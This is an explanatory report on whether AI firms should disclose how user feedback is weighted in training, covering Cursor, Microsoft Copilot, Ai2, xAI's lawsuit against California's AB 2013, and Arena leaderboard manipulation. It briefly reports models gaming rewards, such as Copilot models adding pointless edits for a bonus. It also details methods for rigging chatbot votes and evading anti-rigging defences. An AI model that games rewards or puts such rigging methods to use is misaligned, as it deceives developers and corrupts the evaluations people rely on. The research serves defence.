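The formula penalizes each additional unit of effort less than the one before. With the invented values *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty is 2 points for three units of effort, 4 for eight, and 6 for fifteen. Training therefore pushes the model more strongly to be quick on easy tasks than to cut hard ones short. Cursor did not say which values of *k* and *q* it used or how it weighted the different kinds of effort, so a rival that copies the formula still has to pay for its own tuning.

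The same report describes a case where publication clearly did help another company. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download. This saved Cursor the cost of pretraining a model of that size. But Cursor used the finished model, which is far more valuable than a description of how Moonshot had rewarded it during training.

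Cursor then trained the model further on code and built infrastructure that can run hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in a single cluster, each a complete programming environment. The gain was largest on Cursor's internal benchmark, which uses tasks from its own engineers' sessions, a kind of work that only Cursor could observe. The score there rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On a public benchmark of software problems in several languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi.

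Cursor does not seem to have suffered from its openness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, as a rival to GPT-5.5 in coding at a lower price. An average task cost $0.44 with Composer's fast mode, compared with $4.14 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. User feedback may explain only part of this performance. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, including some in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and automated tests determined the reward.

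### Copilot's discarded bonus

Microsoft published more exact numbers in November 2026. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a reward that is either 0 or 1. Automatic checks reject faulty edits, and an AI grader then scores the quality of the rest, with a pass mark of 0.8. Users' reactions affect the reward only indirectly, through the grader's instructions, so a system like this has no weight for user feedback that a company could disclose. Over 24 rounds, Microsoft compared the grader's verdicts with records of suggestions that programmers had accepted or dismissed, and had an AI agent rewrite the instructions to reduce the disagreements.

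The report also gives the full details of a reward that failed. Microsoft wanted the model to propose several related edits at once, so one version of the reward added 0.1 to the score of a good answer with two edits, added 0.2 for three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. The models then added pointless edits such as trivial comments. Microsoft compared nine candidate models trained with variants of this bonus to nine trained without it. The typical acceptance rate on its main offline benchmark was 30.7% with the bonus and 34.4% without. Microsoft draws no statistical conclusion because the two groups differed in other ways, but it dropped the bonus.

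A competitor can now skip that experiment, which saves it a modest amount of work. But it cannot calibrate a grader in the same way without its own records of what programmers accept. Things other than the reward also matter to programmers. Without changing the model, Microsoft cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4% by no longer showing people suggestions they had already ignored.

### Open recipes

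Some developers publish nearly everything. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, documents each stage of post-training in *Olmo 3* (2025), from example answers through preference data to reinforcement learning, and names the datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed this recipe for its own models, using 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and left out only the reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces when a change in behaviour appeared in Ai2's models and in Apertus, a Swiss model, using the intermediate versions that their developers released after each stage.

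Full disclosure therefore makes copying easy, as people who object on competitive grounds predict. But Ai2 wants people to copy its work, and it has no mass-market chatbot to protect. Its recipe uses public material, including about 302,000 example answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ai2's case is good evidence that outsiders can use a complete recipe, but it doesn't help much in estimating what a commercial company would lose by publishing one.

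### What a rival would still need

| Developer | What it published | What it kept back | What a rival would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | Labels, selection method and results in 2023, plus data and code by its own account | Most details of its later rewards | A large audience to test on |
| Cursor (Composer) | The training cycle, two exploits, the form of the length penalty | The weights and the list of live signals | Users' reactions and the training infrastructure |
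| Microsoft | The grader's pass marks and a discarded bonus | The name of the grading model | Records of accepted and dismissed suggestions |
| Ai2 | Data, training stages and intermediate models | Little | Computing power |

Getting enough user feedback is harder for a newcomer than getting the formula. RLinf had Cursor's method but no users, so it trained on feedback from another AI model. Chai's results also suggest that data is the larger obstacle, since its method gave a small gain with little data and a large one with a lot.

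This argument is weaker between companies that all have many users. If OpenAI published its reward weights, Google and Microsoft could try them on their own data the next day, even if they then had to adjust them. The closest test of this is among the coding companies, because Cursor, JetBrains and Microsoft all have users and all publish their methods. Cursor still withheld the numbers for Composer that would have been most useful to the other two.

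The main reason for caution is that these companies chose what to disclose. Companies that disclose voluntarily can pick whatever harms them least and benefits them most, such as by attracting customers and recruits. Those that expect disclosure to hurt them are missing from the sample, like xAI, which is fighting in court against having to describe its training data. A law requiring companies to publish the current weights they give user reactions would expose the details that Cursor left out, although X has published such numbers for its feed. Compulsory disclosure could therefore do more harm than anything seen at Chai or Cursor.

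The risk of disclosing these details would depend partly on timing. Microsoft gave exact figures for a bonus it had already abandoned, and Cursor described exploits it had already fixed. Outsiders learned a good deal from both about how rewards go wrong, while a competitor that copied Microsoft's figures would have got a worse model.

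## xAI's trade-secret challenge to California's training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, has gone to court to resist compulsory disclosure. On December 29, 2025, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing a law on training data that was about to take effect. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns data and not rewards. It is still close to a court test of the competition objection, because xAI had to tell a judge what its rivals would gain.

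### What the law requires

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers who offer a generative AI system to the public in California, whether or not they charge for it, to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, lists the topics, which include where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains personal information.

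The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022. Developers must also post a summary when they substantially update a system. Such updates include retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

AB 2013 exempts some systems used for security, aviation and defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It sets no penalties of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) expected the attorney general to enforce the law through California's Unfair Competition Law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance on how detailed a training-data summary must be.

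The law does not cover reward weights. A weight is a setting the developer chooses, not a dataset, and none of the law's 12 topics concerns how training scores an answer.

The statute probably covers users' ratings. Its definition of training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning a model, which seems to cover ratings used to train a reward model or the chatbot itself, and perhaps ratings used only in tests before launch. No court has ruled on this, and the statute does not define "dataset". If ratings count, disclosures on several of the topics would give users facts they cannot easily get now.

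| Topic in AB 2013 | What it could reveal about thumbs ratings |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | That the ratings come from the product's users |
| Number of data points, as a range if the developer prefers | Roughly how many ratings the developer used |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Whether the developer discards suspicious ratings and why, but not how |
| Period of collection and date of first use | When ratings began to influence the models |

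The date of first use would have helped establish whether ratings had shaped versions of GPT-4o before the sycophantic one, a question OpenAI left open. But a company that wants to reveal as little as possible could include ratings in a broader category, such as user data, and give one date and one range for the whole category.

### Why xAI wants secrecy

xAI set out its case in January 2026 in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A model is only as good as its data, the company argues, so developers look for sources that their competitors have missed. It gives the example of legal data. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that also uses Justia, a legal information site, may end up with a better model. If it had to name Justia, its rivals could go and get the same material.

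xAI makes similar claims about the size of its datasets, which would show rivals how much they lack, and about its cleaning methods, which reflect what it thinks improves a model. It also describes how it guards this information. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as they need them, and the company runs simulated security breaches.

xAI argues that the public would gain almost nothing in return. It says that consumers judge a chatbot by its performance, and that it already publishes test results, including on political bias. In its view, only competitors have the expertise to use details about datasets, so the law "hands competitors a roadmap". In March 2026 xAI repeated the argument to the Supreme Court in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supports drug manufacturers fighting a price-disclosure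 law in Oregon. In the brief, xAI calls its training process its "secret sauce" and mentions its training data alongside Coca-Cola's formula.

The argument about sources is weak when applied to ratings, because a rival that learns OpenAI trains on ChatGPT's thumbs ratings still can't get them, whereas it could visit a source like Justia. xAI has a stronger argument that the mixture is also valuable, including how it balances text, images and audio. A reward weight is the same kind of information, a number that a developer arrives at through costly trials. Yet X, the social network that xAI owns and operates according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, has published the weights it uses to rank posts in its feed.

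### What counts as a trade secret

California and federal law define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. A new combination of public facts can qualify, so a company could claim the mix of signals in its training reward as a trade secret even though everyone can see the thumbs-up button.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that specific instructions are easier to claim as trade secrets than general descriptions. A competitor could use specific instructions to make the product, but would learn much less from a general description. For example, if xAI had invented a better rule for filtering data, it could tell the public that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

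By this standard, a list of the usual reward signals, such as correctness and safety, is general information, though an unusual signal might not be. The exact weights given to each signal are closer to a recipe. But they transfer poorly between companies, so a company claiming them as a trade secret would still have to show that a rival could profit from them.

A company also can't claim trade-secret protection for information that is already public. OpenAI has disclosed that it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, so it could no longer claim that fact as a secret, though it could still claim how much weight it gave those ratings.

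### The outright-taking claim

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the federal government research data in order to register its pesticides, and it objected to a law that allowed officials to disclose the data. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking if the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, but not if the law already allowed disclosure, because the company then had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

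xAI relies on the Court's statement that, for a trade secret, "the right to exclude others is central" to the property. Publication ends that right permanently. xAI therefore argues that AB 2013 is an outright taking, which lawyers call a per se taking, much as if the state had seized its land to build a road. If the court agreed, California would have to pay compensation without any weighing of costs and benefits, and the law provides for none.

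Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won this argument for a trade secret. California would not acquire xAI's secrets, because a secret stops existing once everyone knows it. xAI would also have to show that the required summary reveals the secret itself, not just clues to it. And California can describe publication as a condition of doing business in the state, which companies can refuse by staying out. That defence is much weaker for models released before the law existed, because their developers can't undo the decision to release them there.

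xAI's theory would fit a duty to publish exact reward weights better than it fits AB 2013. The parties can dispute whether a summary of datasets reveals a trade secret, but a law requiring exact weights would demand the secret itself. If the duty applied only to future models, California could still argue that companies had a choice.

### The three *Penn Central* factors

A regulation that falls short of an outright taking can still interfere with property so severely that the government must pay. To decide, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, whether the regulation upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose.

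**Economic harm.** xAI says that rivals could use its disclosures to replicate its models. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much damage, and the same doubt applies to a list of reward signals. Disclosing the weight given to each signal would save a competitor some tuning experiments, a real loss but a small one compared with the value of the whole model. A court might not make that comparison, though. xAI cites an earlier ruling to argue that disclosure destroys a trade secret's entire value. If the judges consider only the value of the secret itself, disclosing even a minor one would count as a total loss.

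xAI began developing its models in the spring of 2023, before California's legislature took up AB 2013 in January 2024, and says it had no reason to expect that it would have to reveal its data. Hattingh replies that California has long required disclosures about products such as cleaning supplies, cookware and pesticides. There was also no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, because the industry was too new.

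In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in the Oregon drug-price case. It held that drug manufacturers could not reasonably expect secrecy because they had chosen to enter a "highly regulated" industry. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI warned that this reasoning would put all proprietary information at risk. AI companies faced few specific regulations in 2023, so the reasoning may not apply to them yet, but it will apply more readily as regulation grows.

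Whether developers could successfully challenge a duty to publish reward weights could depend on timing. Developers keep changing their rewards, so if a state announced the duty well in advance, it would soon apply only to weights that companies had chosen knowing they would have to publish them. Under *Monsanto*, they would have little basis for objecting. An order to publish the weights behind existing models would be much easier to challenge.

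**Character of the action.** A duty to publish rewards might be easier to defend here than AB 2013. It is plausible that few consumers would know what to make of the number of data points in a dataset, while users have a more obvious reason to care how much weight their ratings carry. But Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators could satisfy part of the public interest in training data. That may apply even more to weights, which are hard to interpret on their own.

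One of xAI's most useful precedents is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which concerned a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose each brand's added ingredients in descending order of quantity. Another federal appeals court found that this was a taking, partly because the lists would make the products easier to reverse-engineer. According to the lead opinion, a state must "show more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable trade secrets.

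The ruling suggests that ranking reward signals by importance could cause trouble even if no numbers are given. The comparison with cigarettes is limited, though, because a chatbot company can't buy the same users' ratings as its rival in the way a cigarette maker can buy the same ingredients.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement of AB 2013 against the company while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The judge accepted that xAI had the right to sue. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that California had declined to rule out enforcement, which made the threat to xAI credible.

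The takings claim failed because it was too general. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Bernal as acknowledging that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But xAI had mostly described the AI industry rather than itself. As PPC Land recounts, xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It didn't allege that it used any unique dataset, that its datasets were unusually large or small, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

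A company must describe a secret to prove that it has one, which is understandably difficult. But xAI pointed out that courts have issued protective orders to keep AI training data confidential during lawsuits, so it could have asked to give the details under such an order. The ruling left the competition objection unproven but did not refute it. A company challenging a requirement to publish reward weights could be much more specific, because it could point to the numbers.

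xAI also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wanted the judge to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Bernal instead found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between products. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical data before relying on it.

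Bernal therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI had questioned whether its disclosures would have any value to consumers. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, but he allowed that further evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use or that the law is broader than necessary. In the text that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, but not a likelihood.

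He found xAI's claim that the law is too vague to follow less persuasive. xAI had objected that the statute doesn't define "dataset", but he noted that the company used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

Much of this reasoning would also support a duty to disclose rewards, but a duty to disclose exact weights would be less likely to meet the requirement that a law be no more extensive than necessary. A company could argue that publishing how often its feedback signal favors flattery would inform people just as well and reveal less.

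### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom". The company again asked for strict scrutiny and repeated its claims about trade secrets and vagueness. In its reply in September, as Popular AI summarises it, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect.

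California answered that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias. It added that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing for itself and 28 scholars and organisations, compared the summaries to ingredient labels. It noted that xAI's lawyers had also compared training data to ingredients when they argued for trade-secret protection at a hearing in February. It urged the court to use a more lenient test than Bernal had, one that allows states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information about products. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also asked for a more lenient test, according to Knight Institute's *xAI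 v. Bonta* (2026).

The comparison to food labels works well for a list of reward signals, but less well for weights. Food labels list ingredients in order of weight, but they generally don't give the amount of each or explain how to combine them.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy defends disclosure on safety grounds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which outlines plans for its own brief. The group believes that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to help make chemical or biological weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed that data.

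The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The answer matters for reward weights because a principle that lets states require a summary of datasets might also let them require the settings used in training. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

Winning this appeal would give xAI only temporary relief, because the appeal is about the injunction. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over, and AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. The appeals court may also block only part of the law. In November, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the state's rules on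 indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

### What companies have posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all posted summaries under AB 2013. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary names broad groups of sources, including public material, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from users and human trainers. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI lists public internet data, third-party material and user data. A category such as "information from users" could mean prompts, uploaded files or thumbs ratings, so readers can't tell whether ratings are included. Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's.

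Nobody has publicly traced a commercial loss to these summaries. The best evidence that they are harmless comes from xAI, which posted its own the day after it sued. In its motion, xAI calls this a limited disclosure that "does not reveal its trade secrets". By xAI's own account, a company can name its broad groups of sources without giving away anything valuable, but xAI fears that California will demand more. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts summaries like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI's claim will be much weaker.

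However, the summaries are harmless largely because they contain so little information. They suggest that companies can safely reveal that user data enters training, which is roughly the first of the five levels of disclosure, but they don't show whether disclosing weights is safe. Users also learn little new about ratings from them. European law, which also requires a public summary, has its own rules for protecting confidential information.

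### Laws that let companies redact

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, avoid this dispute by exempting trade secrets. Neither law is about how developers weigh user feedback. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the state must leave them out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims, but warns that they may undercut transparency. Hattingh also expects these laws to hold up better in court, partly because the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing about datasets, but thinks the exemptions create other problems.

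The main problem is that the company decides, at least initially, what is secret. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the Knight Institute, objects to this in the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, saying of the California case that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions as far as it can, and to keep the full version for five years. But this restrains a company only if someone with access to the full version checks it.

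If a law requiring companies to disclose their reward compositions allowed redaction, they would probably publish the list of signals and black out the weights, which would perhaps be sensible. But a company could also black out a signal because it was embarrassing, such as a reward for keeping people talking, and claim it was a trade secret, and readers would have no way to check.

xAI's lawsuit shows why someone should be able to challenge such claims. The company said that the sources, size and cleaning of its data were all trade secrets, but when it had to support this in court, it did not identify one specifically enough to persuade the judge. Under a law like SB 53, it could have redacted all three without having to convince a judge first.

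## Coordinated votes on chatbots: a public leaderboard and a chatbot that learned from its users

Neither xAI nor OpenAI has published how much weight user ratings carry in its chatbot's training, so outsiders can't test whether knowing the weight would help a rating campaign. The nearest substitute is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website that publicly ranks chatbots by applying a published formula to users' votes. Arena shows a visitor two answers to the same prompt without naming the models, and the visitor votes for the better answer.

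People have good reasons to rig the leaderboard. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the site and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Prediction markets settle bets on the ranking. The votes may also influence training indirectly, since Arena shares conversations with developers working to improve their models, according to its *FAQ*.

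### How votes become a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It gives each chatbot a rating *r*, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one chatbot beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400))

Two chatbots with equal ratings should each win half the time, while a chatbot rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so a vote between two chatbots can slightly change the rating of a third.

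### Recognising the target

An attacker who wants to promote a certain model must first work out which answers it wrote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers and members of Arena's team, describes two ways to do this. Asking "Who are you?" identified every model tested more than 90% of the time, though usually only by family name. But Arena discards votes when an answer names its model, so the researchers also collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With the best prompts, the classifier recognised most target models more than 95% of the time.

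They then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard, using about 1.67 million real votes. When the classifier identified the target, the attacker voted for it, or against it to push it down, and otherwise abstained.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th, to harm a rival | 3,125 | 196,000 |
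| 129th (last) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as the third-placed model, which was hard to push down because it already had more than 77,000 votes.

The attacker needs so many prompts because each battle involves only two of the 129 models, which means the target appears in about 1.6% of battles. The simulation assumed that all models appear about equally often. In a reply to critics, Arena wrote that it shows the best models more often than others, so an attacker targeting one of those would need fewer prompts.

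The cost of an attack has three parts. If the attacker needs *N* actions and the site allows *m* per account, the total is:

(*N*/*m*, rounded up) × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of the classifier

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the attack costs about $440, the price of the classifier. Arena already had some defences, including bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, so an actual attack would have cost more.

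A developer promoting its own model can recognize that model's answers more easily. It can log everything the model writes and check each Arena answer against the log, or add a hidden statistical watermark to the text.

### Rigging the other battles

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise the target's ranking by voting in battles in which it doesn't appear. Suppose the target is just behind model B, and the attacker sees a battle between B and a weaker model, C. A vote for C lowers B's rating. It also raises C's, which makes the target's past wins over C count for more.

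In a simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of those already cast, this method raised models by about 10 places on average. Rigging votes only when the target model appeared raised it by about 4. The method still raised the target by 5 or 6 places when it never appeared. Min and colleagues write in their abstract that "hundreds" of votes can improve a ranking. This may be true where ratings are close together, but the 10-place gain took about 2,000 votes per place.

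The researchers also varied what the attacker knew, so the experiment is a rare direct test of how much disclosure helps an attacker. One version of the attack used the full voting records to calculate the effect of each possible vote. The other used only the ratings on the public leaderboard. When the attacker could identify every model, both versions did about equally well. In a more realistic test with 25 models and an imperfect classifier for identifying them, the attacker gained about 5 places on average with the records and 3 without them.

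Publishing the voting records therefore helped the attacker, but the ratings alone were enough for a successful attack, and a leaderboard has to publish those. A chatbot company is in a better position because it doesn't have to publish a running score for each kind of answer.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Some attacks need no false votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated a group that submits only prompts on which its favourite model does well and then votes for whichever answer is better. They used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 such votes raised models by as many as 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when all the added prompts were in Hungarian. As few as 500 prompts changed some rankings.

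A filter that looks for dishonest votes would miss this attack. Arena could watch for a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but the researchers gained up to 14 places by choosing prompts based on less obvious traits, such as whether they required creativity or maths. They suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that adding many votes to one group has little effect on the rankings.

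The same tactic might work on a chatbot's thumbs-up button. A group could ask thousands of questions about a subject few other users ask about, and rate the answers sincerely. The reward model would then learn what makes a good answer on that subject mostly from the group's ratings.

Fleisig and colleagues found that a ranking with more votes is harder to manipulate, because the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. In their data, moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, which was less than 2% of the total. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same share would be up to about 100,000 votes.

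### Defences and ways around them

| Defence | What it makes harder | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Login and a limit per account | Casting thousands of votes from one account | Obtain more accounts |
| A CAPTCHA for each vote | Cheap automated voting | Pay a solving service |
| Rejecting repeated prompts | Reusing prompts on which the classifier was trained | Train a classifier that also works on new prompts |
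| Suspending users who keep making the same choice | Abstaining unless the target appears | Vote at random in other battles |
| Comparing each user's votes with normal voting | Random or one-sided voting | Add votes that follow the public ranking |
| Discarding unlikely results | Votes for heavy underdogs | Concentrate on closer battles |

Of these defences, rejecting repeated prompts looks like the most expensive for the attacker. Huang and colleagues estimate that each new prompt would need its own classifier, at about $2.20 each. Moving a model from fifth to first would then take 206,000 prompts and cost roughly $450,000. But Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that also worked on prompts outside its training data. When they tested it on answers from the live site, it recognised 22 to 30 out of 30 answers from each of three models. An attacker with such a classifier would avoid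 most of the $450,000.

The defences based on voting patterns also worked until the attacker adapted. Suspending users who repeatedly abstained removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by voting randomly instead of abstaining. A statistical test that compared each user's votes with normal voting detected both the random voters and the attack that used the full voting records. When the attacker using those records made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.

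Discarding unlikely results also removes honest votes. If the site throws out every vote in which the loser had more than a 70% chance of winning, a battle that the favourite should win three times out of four would lose a quarter of its honest votes, leaving the favourite with a perfect record. The rigging methods still gained at least six places with this filter in use.

Huang and colleagues concede that a site can make an attack more expensive but can't fully stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire real people to vote.

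### What Arena has changed and what it keeps private

Both research teams warned Arena in August and September 2024, before publishing. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no earlier attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. It was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several later defences. In July 2025, the site strengthened its filter for repeated prompts. The filter limits how many copies it keeps of each of the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Arena also began using a language model to find prompts meant to make a chatbot reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes.

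On September 17, 2025, Arena announced a filter for users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". In the announcement, Arena didn't specify which test the filter uses, what its threshold is, or how many votes it removes. But in May 2026, when Arena corrected for a tendency to prefer the left-hand answer in one kind of battle, it described the bias and named the term it had added to its formula. The difference makes sense, because knowing about that correction doesn't help anyone cast a false vote.

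The company also publishes the code that calculates the ranking. When it announced the package, the company, then called LMArena, said it had separated the calculation from the steps that prepare the data. Anyone can check how votes become ratings, but not which votes the site discarded first. In terms of the five levels of disclosure, Arena publishes its weights in full, some of its voting data, and little about the filter that matters most against rigging.

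### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Arena's votes rank chatbots without changing them, whereas Meta planned to train a chatbot on what the public told it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta put on a public web page in 2022. Meta released the model and its code, and promised to publish the conversations too. It also announced that it would use them for further training, so anyone who wanted to disrupt that training could read the plan.

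Meta also published research on how to learn from users when some of them are malicious. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) describes experiments with a classifier that learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from "helpers", who are honest, and "trolls", who mislabel messages on purpose.

With only helpers, the classifier made errors on 4% of messages. When half of the people were trolls and the classifier trained on everything, the error rate rose to 31%. Trolls who only marked unsafe messages as safe still pushed it to 21%. Removing every troll's data brought the error rate down to 8%, which was still above 4% because the classifier had less data to learn from. The 8% is the best result a troll detector could achieve, since reaching it would require the detector to make no mistakes.

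The researchers compared judging each label separately with judging each person by all of their labels. The second approach worked better because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that honest users disagree with the consensus on 10% of messages and trolls on 50%. One disagreement is weak evidence of trolling, but after 20 labels an honest user will have about two disagreements and a troll about ten. If the developer ignores everyone with six or more, it wrongly excludes about 1% of honest users and misses about 2% of trolls.

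This kind of trust score depends on each user's rating history. An attacker who spreads false ratings over thousands of new accounts leaves the developer too little evidence to score any of them. The developer could ignore accounts until they have rated enough answers, but it would then also ignore new and occasional users, who may want different things from regular ones.

A trust score also relies on the assumption that honest people mostly agree. This is reasonable for judging whether a message is abusive, but much less so for judging whether an answer about abortion or immigration was good, where the score could silence a sincere minority. And if trolls outnumber everyone else, they will determine the consensus.

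### Campaigns aimed at chatbot makers

There is no confirmed public case of users coordinating their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to change a commercial chatbot. The protests over GPT-4o were lobbying, because OpenAI knew what the users wanted and could decide whether to agree. A group that manipulates ratings conceals what it wants by mixing its ratings with those of other users.

Coordinated votes can also be sincere. If the people who missed GPT-4o had agreed to press thumbs-down on every answer from its successor, their ratings would have been sincere and hard to call fraudulent, but the group could have had far more influence than its size justified.

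Suppose the campaigners make up 0.1% of users, the same share as the last users of GPT-4o. If everyone receives the same number of answers, and ordinary users rate one answer in 200 (an invented figure) while the campaigners rate every one, the campaigners would supply about a sixth of all ratings. If the company capped the number of ratings it counted from each account at twice the average, their share would fall to about 0.2%. This limit works without the company having to decide who is honest, and publishing it would do little harm, because campaigners who knew the limit would still need more accounts to get around it.

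### Which parts can stay secret

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, because a stolen key is easier to replace than a whole system. By analogy, a company could publish how it turns ratings into rewards and keep only its abuse filters secret, which is roughly what Arena does with votes.

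Kerckhoffs's principle is also a reason to choose a voting rule that holds up when everyone knows it. Fleisig and colleagues point out that Arena's method behaves like the Borda count, which gives candidates points for every rival ranked below them. Strategic voting works in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections, but it seems much less effective in Nauru, which uses a variant that gives far more weight to voters' top choices. Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's variant for chatbots and tested it against an attack that adds copies of other models to the leaderboard. The largest possible gain from the attack fell from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose slightly.

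An abuse filter is a poor substitute for a key, however. A good key is random, so an attacker learns nothing about it by studying ordinary users. But anyone who rates normally most of the time can get past a filter trained to recognize normal rating, as the attackers in Min and colleagues' simulation did. Attackers can also work out a filter's rules by testing it. If a site ignores accounts that cast more than a certain number of votes a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,000, an attacker who can see whether votes counted can find the limit in about ten tests by halving the range each time.

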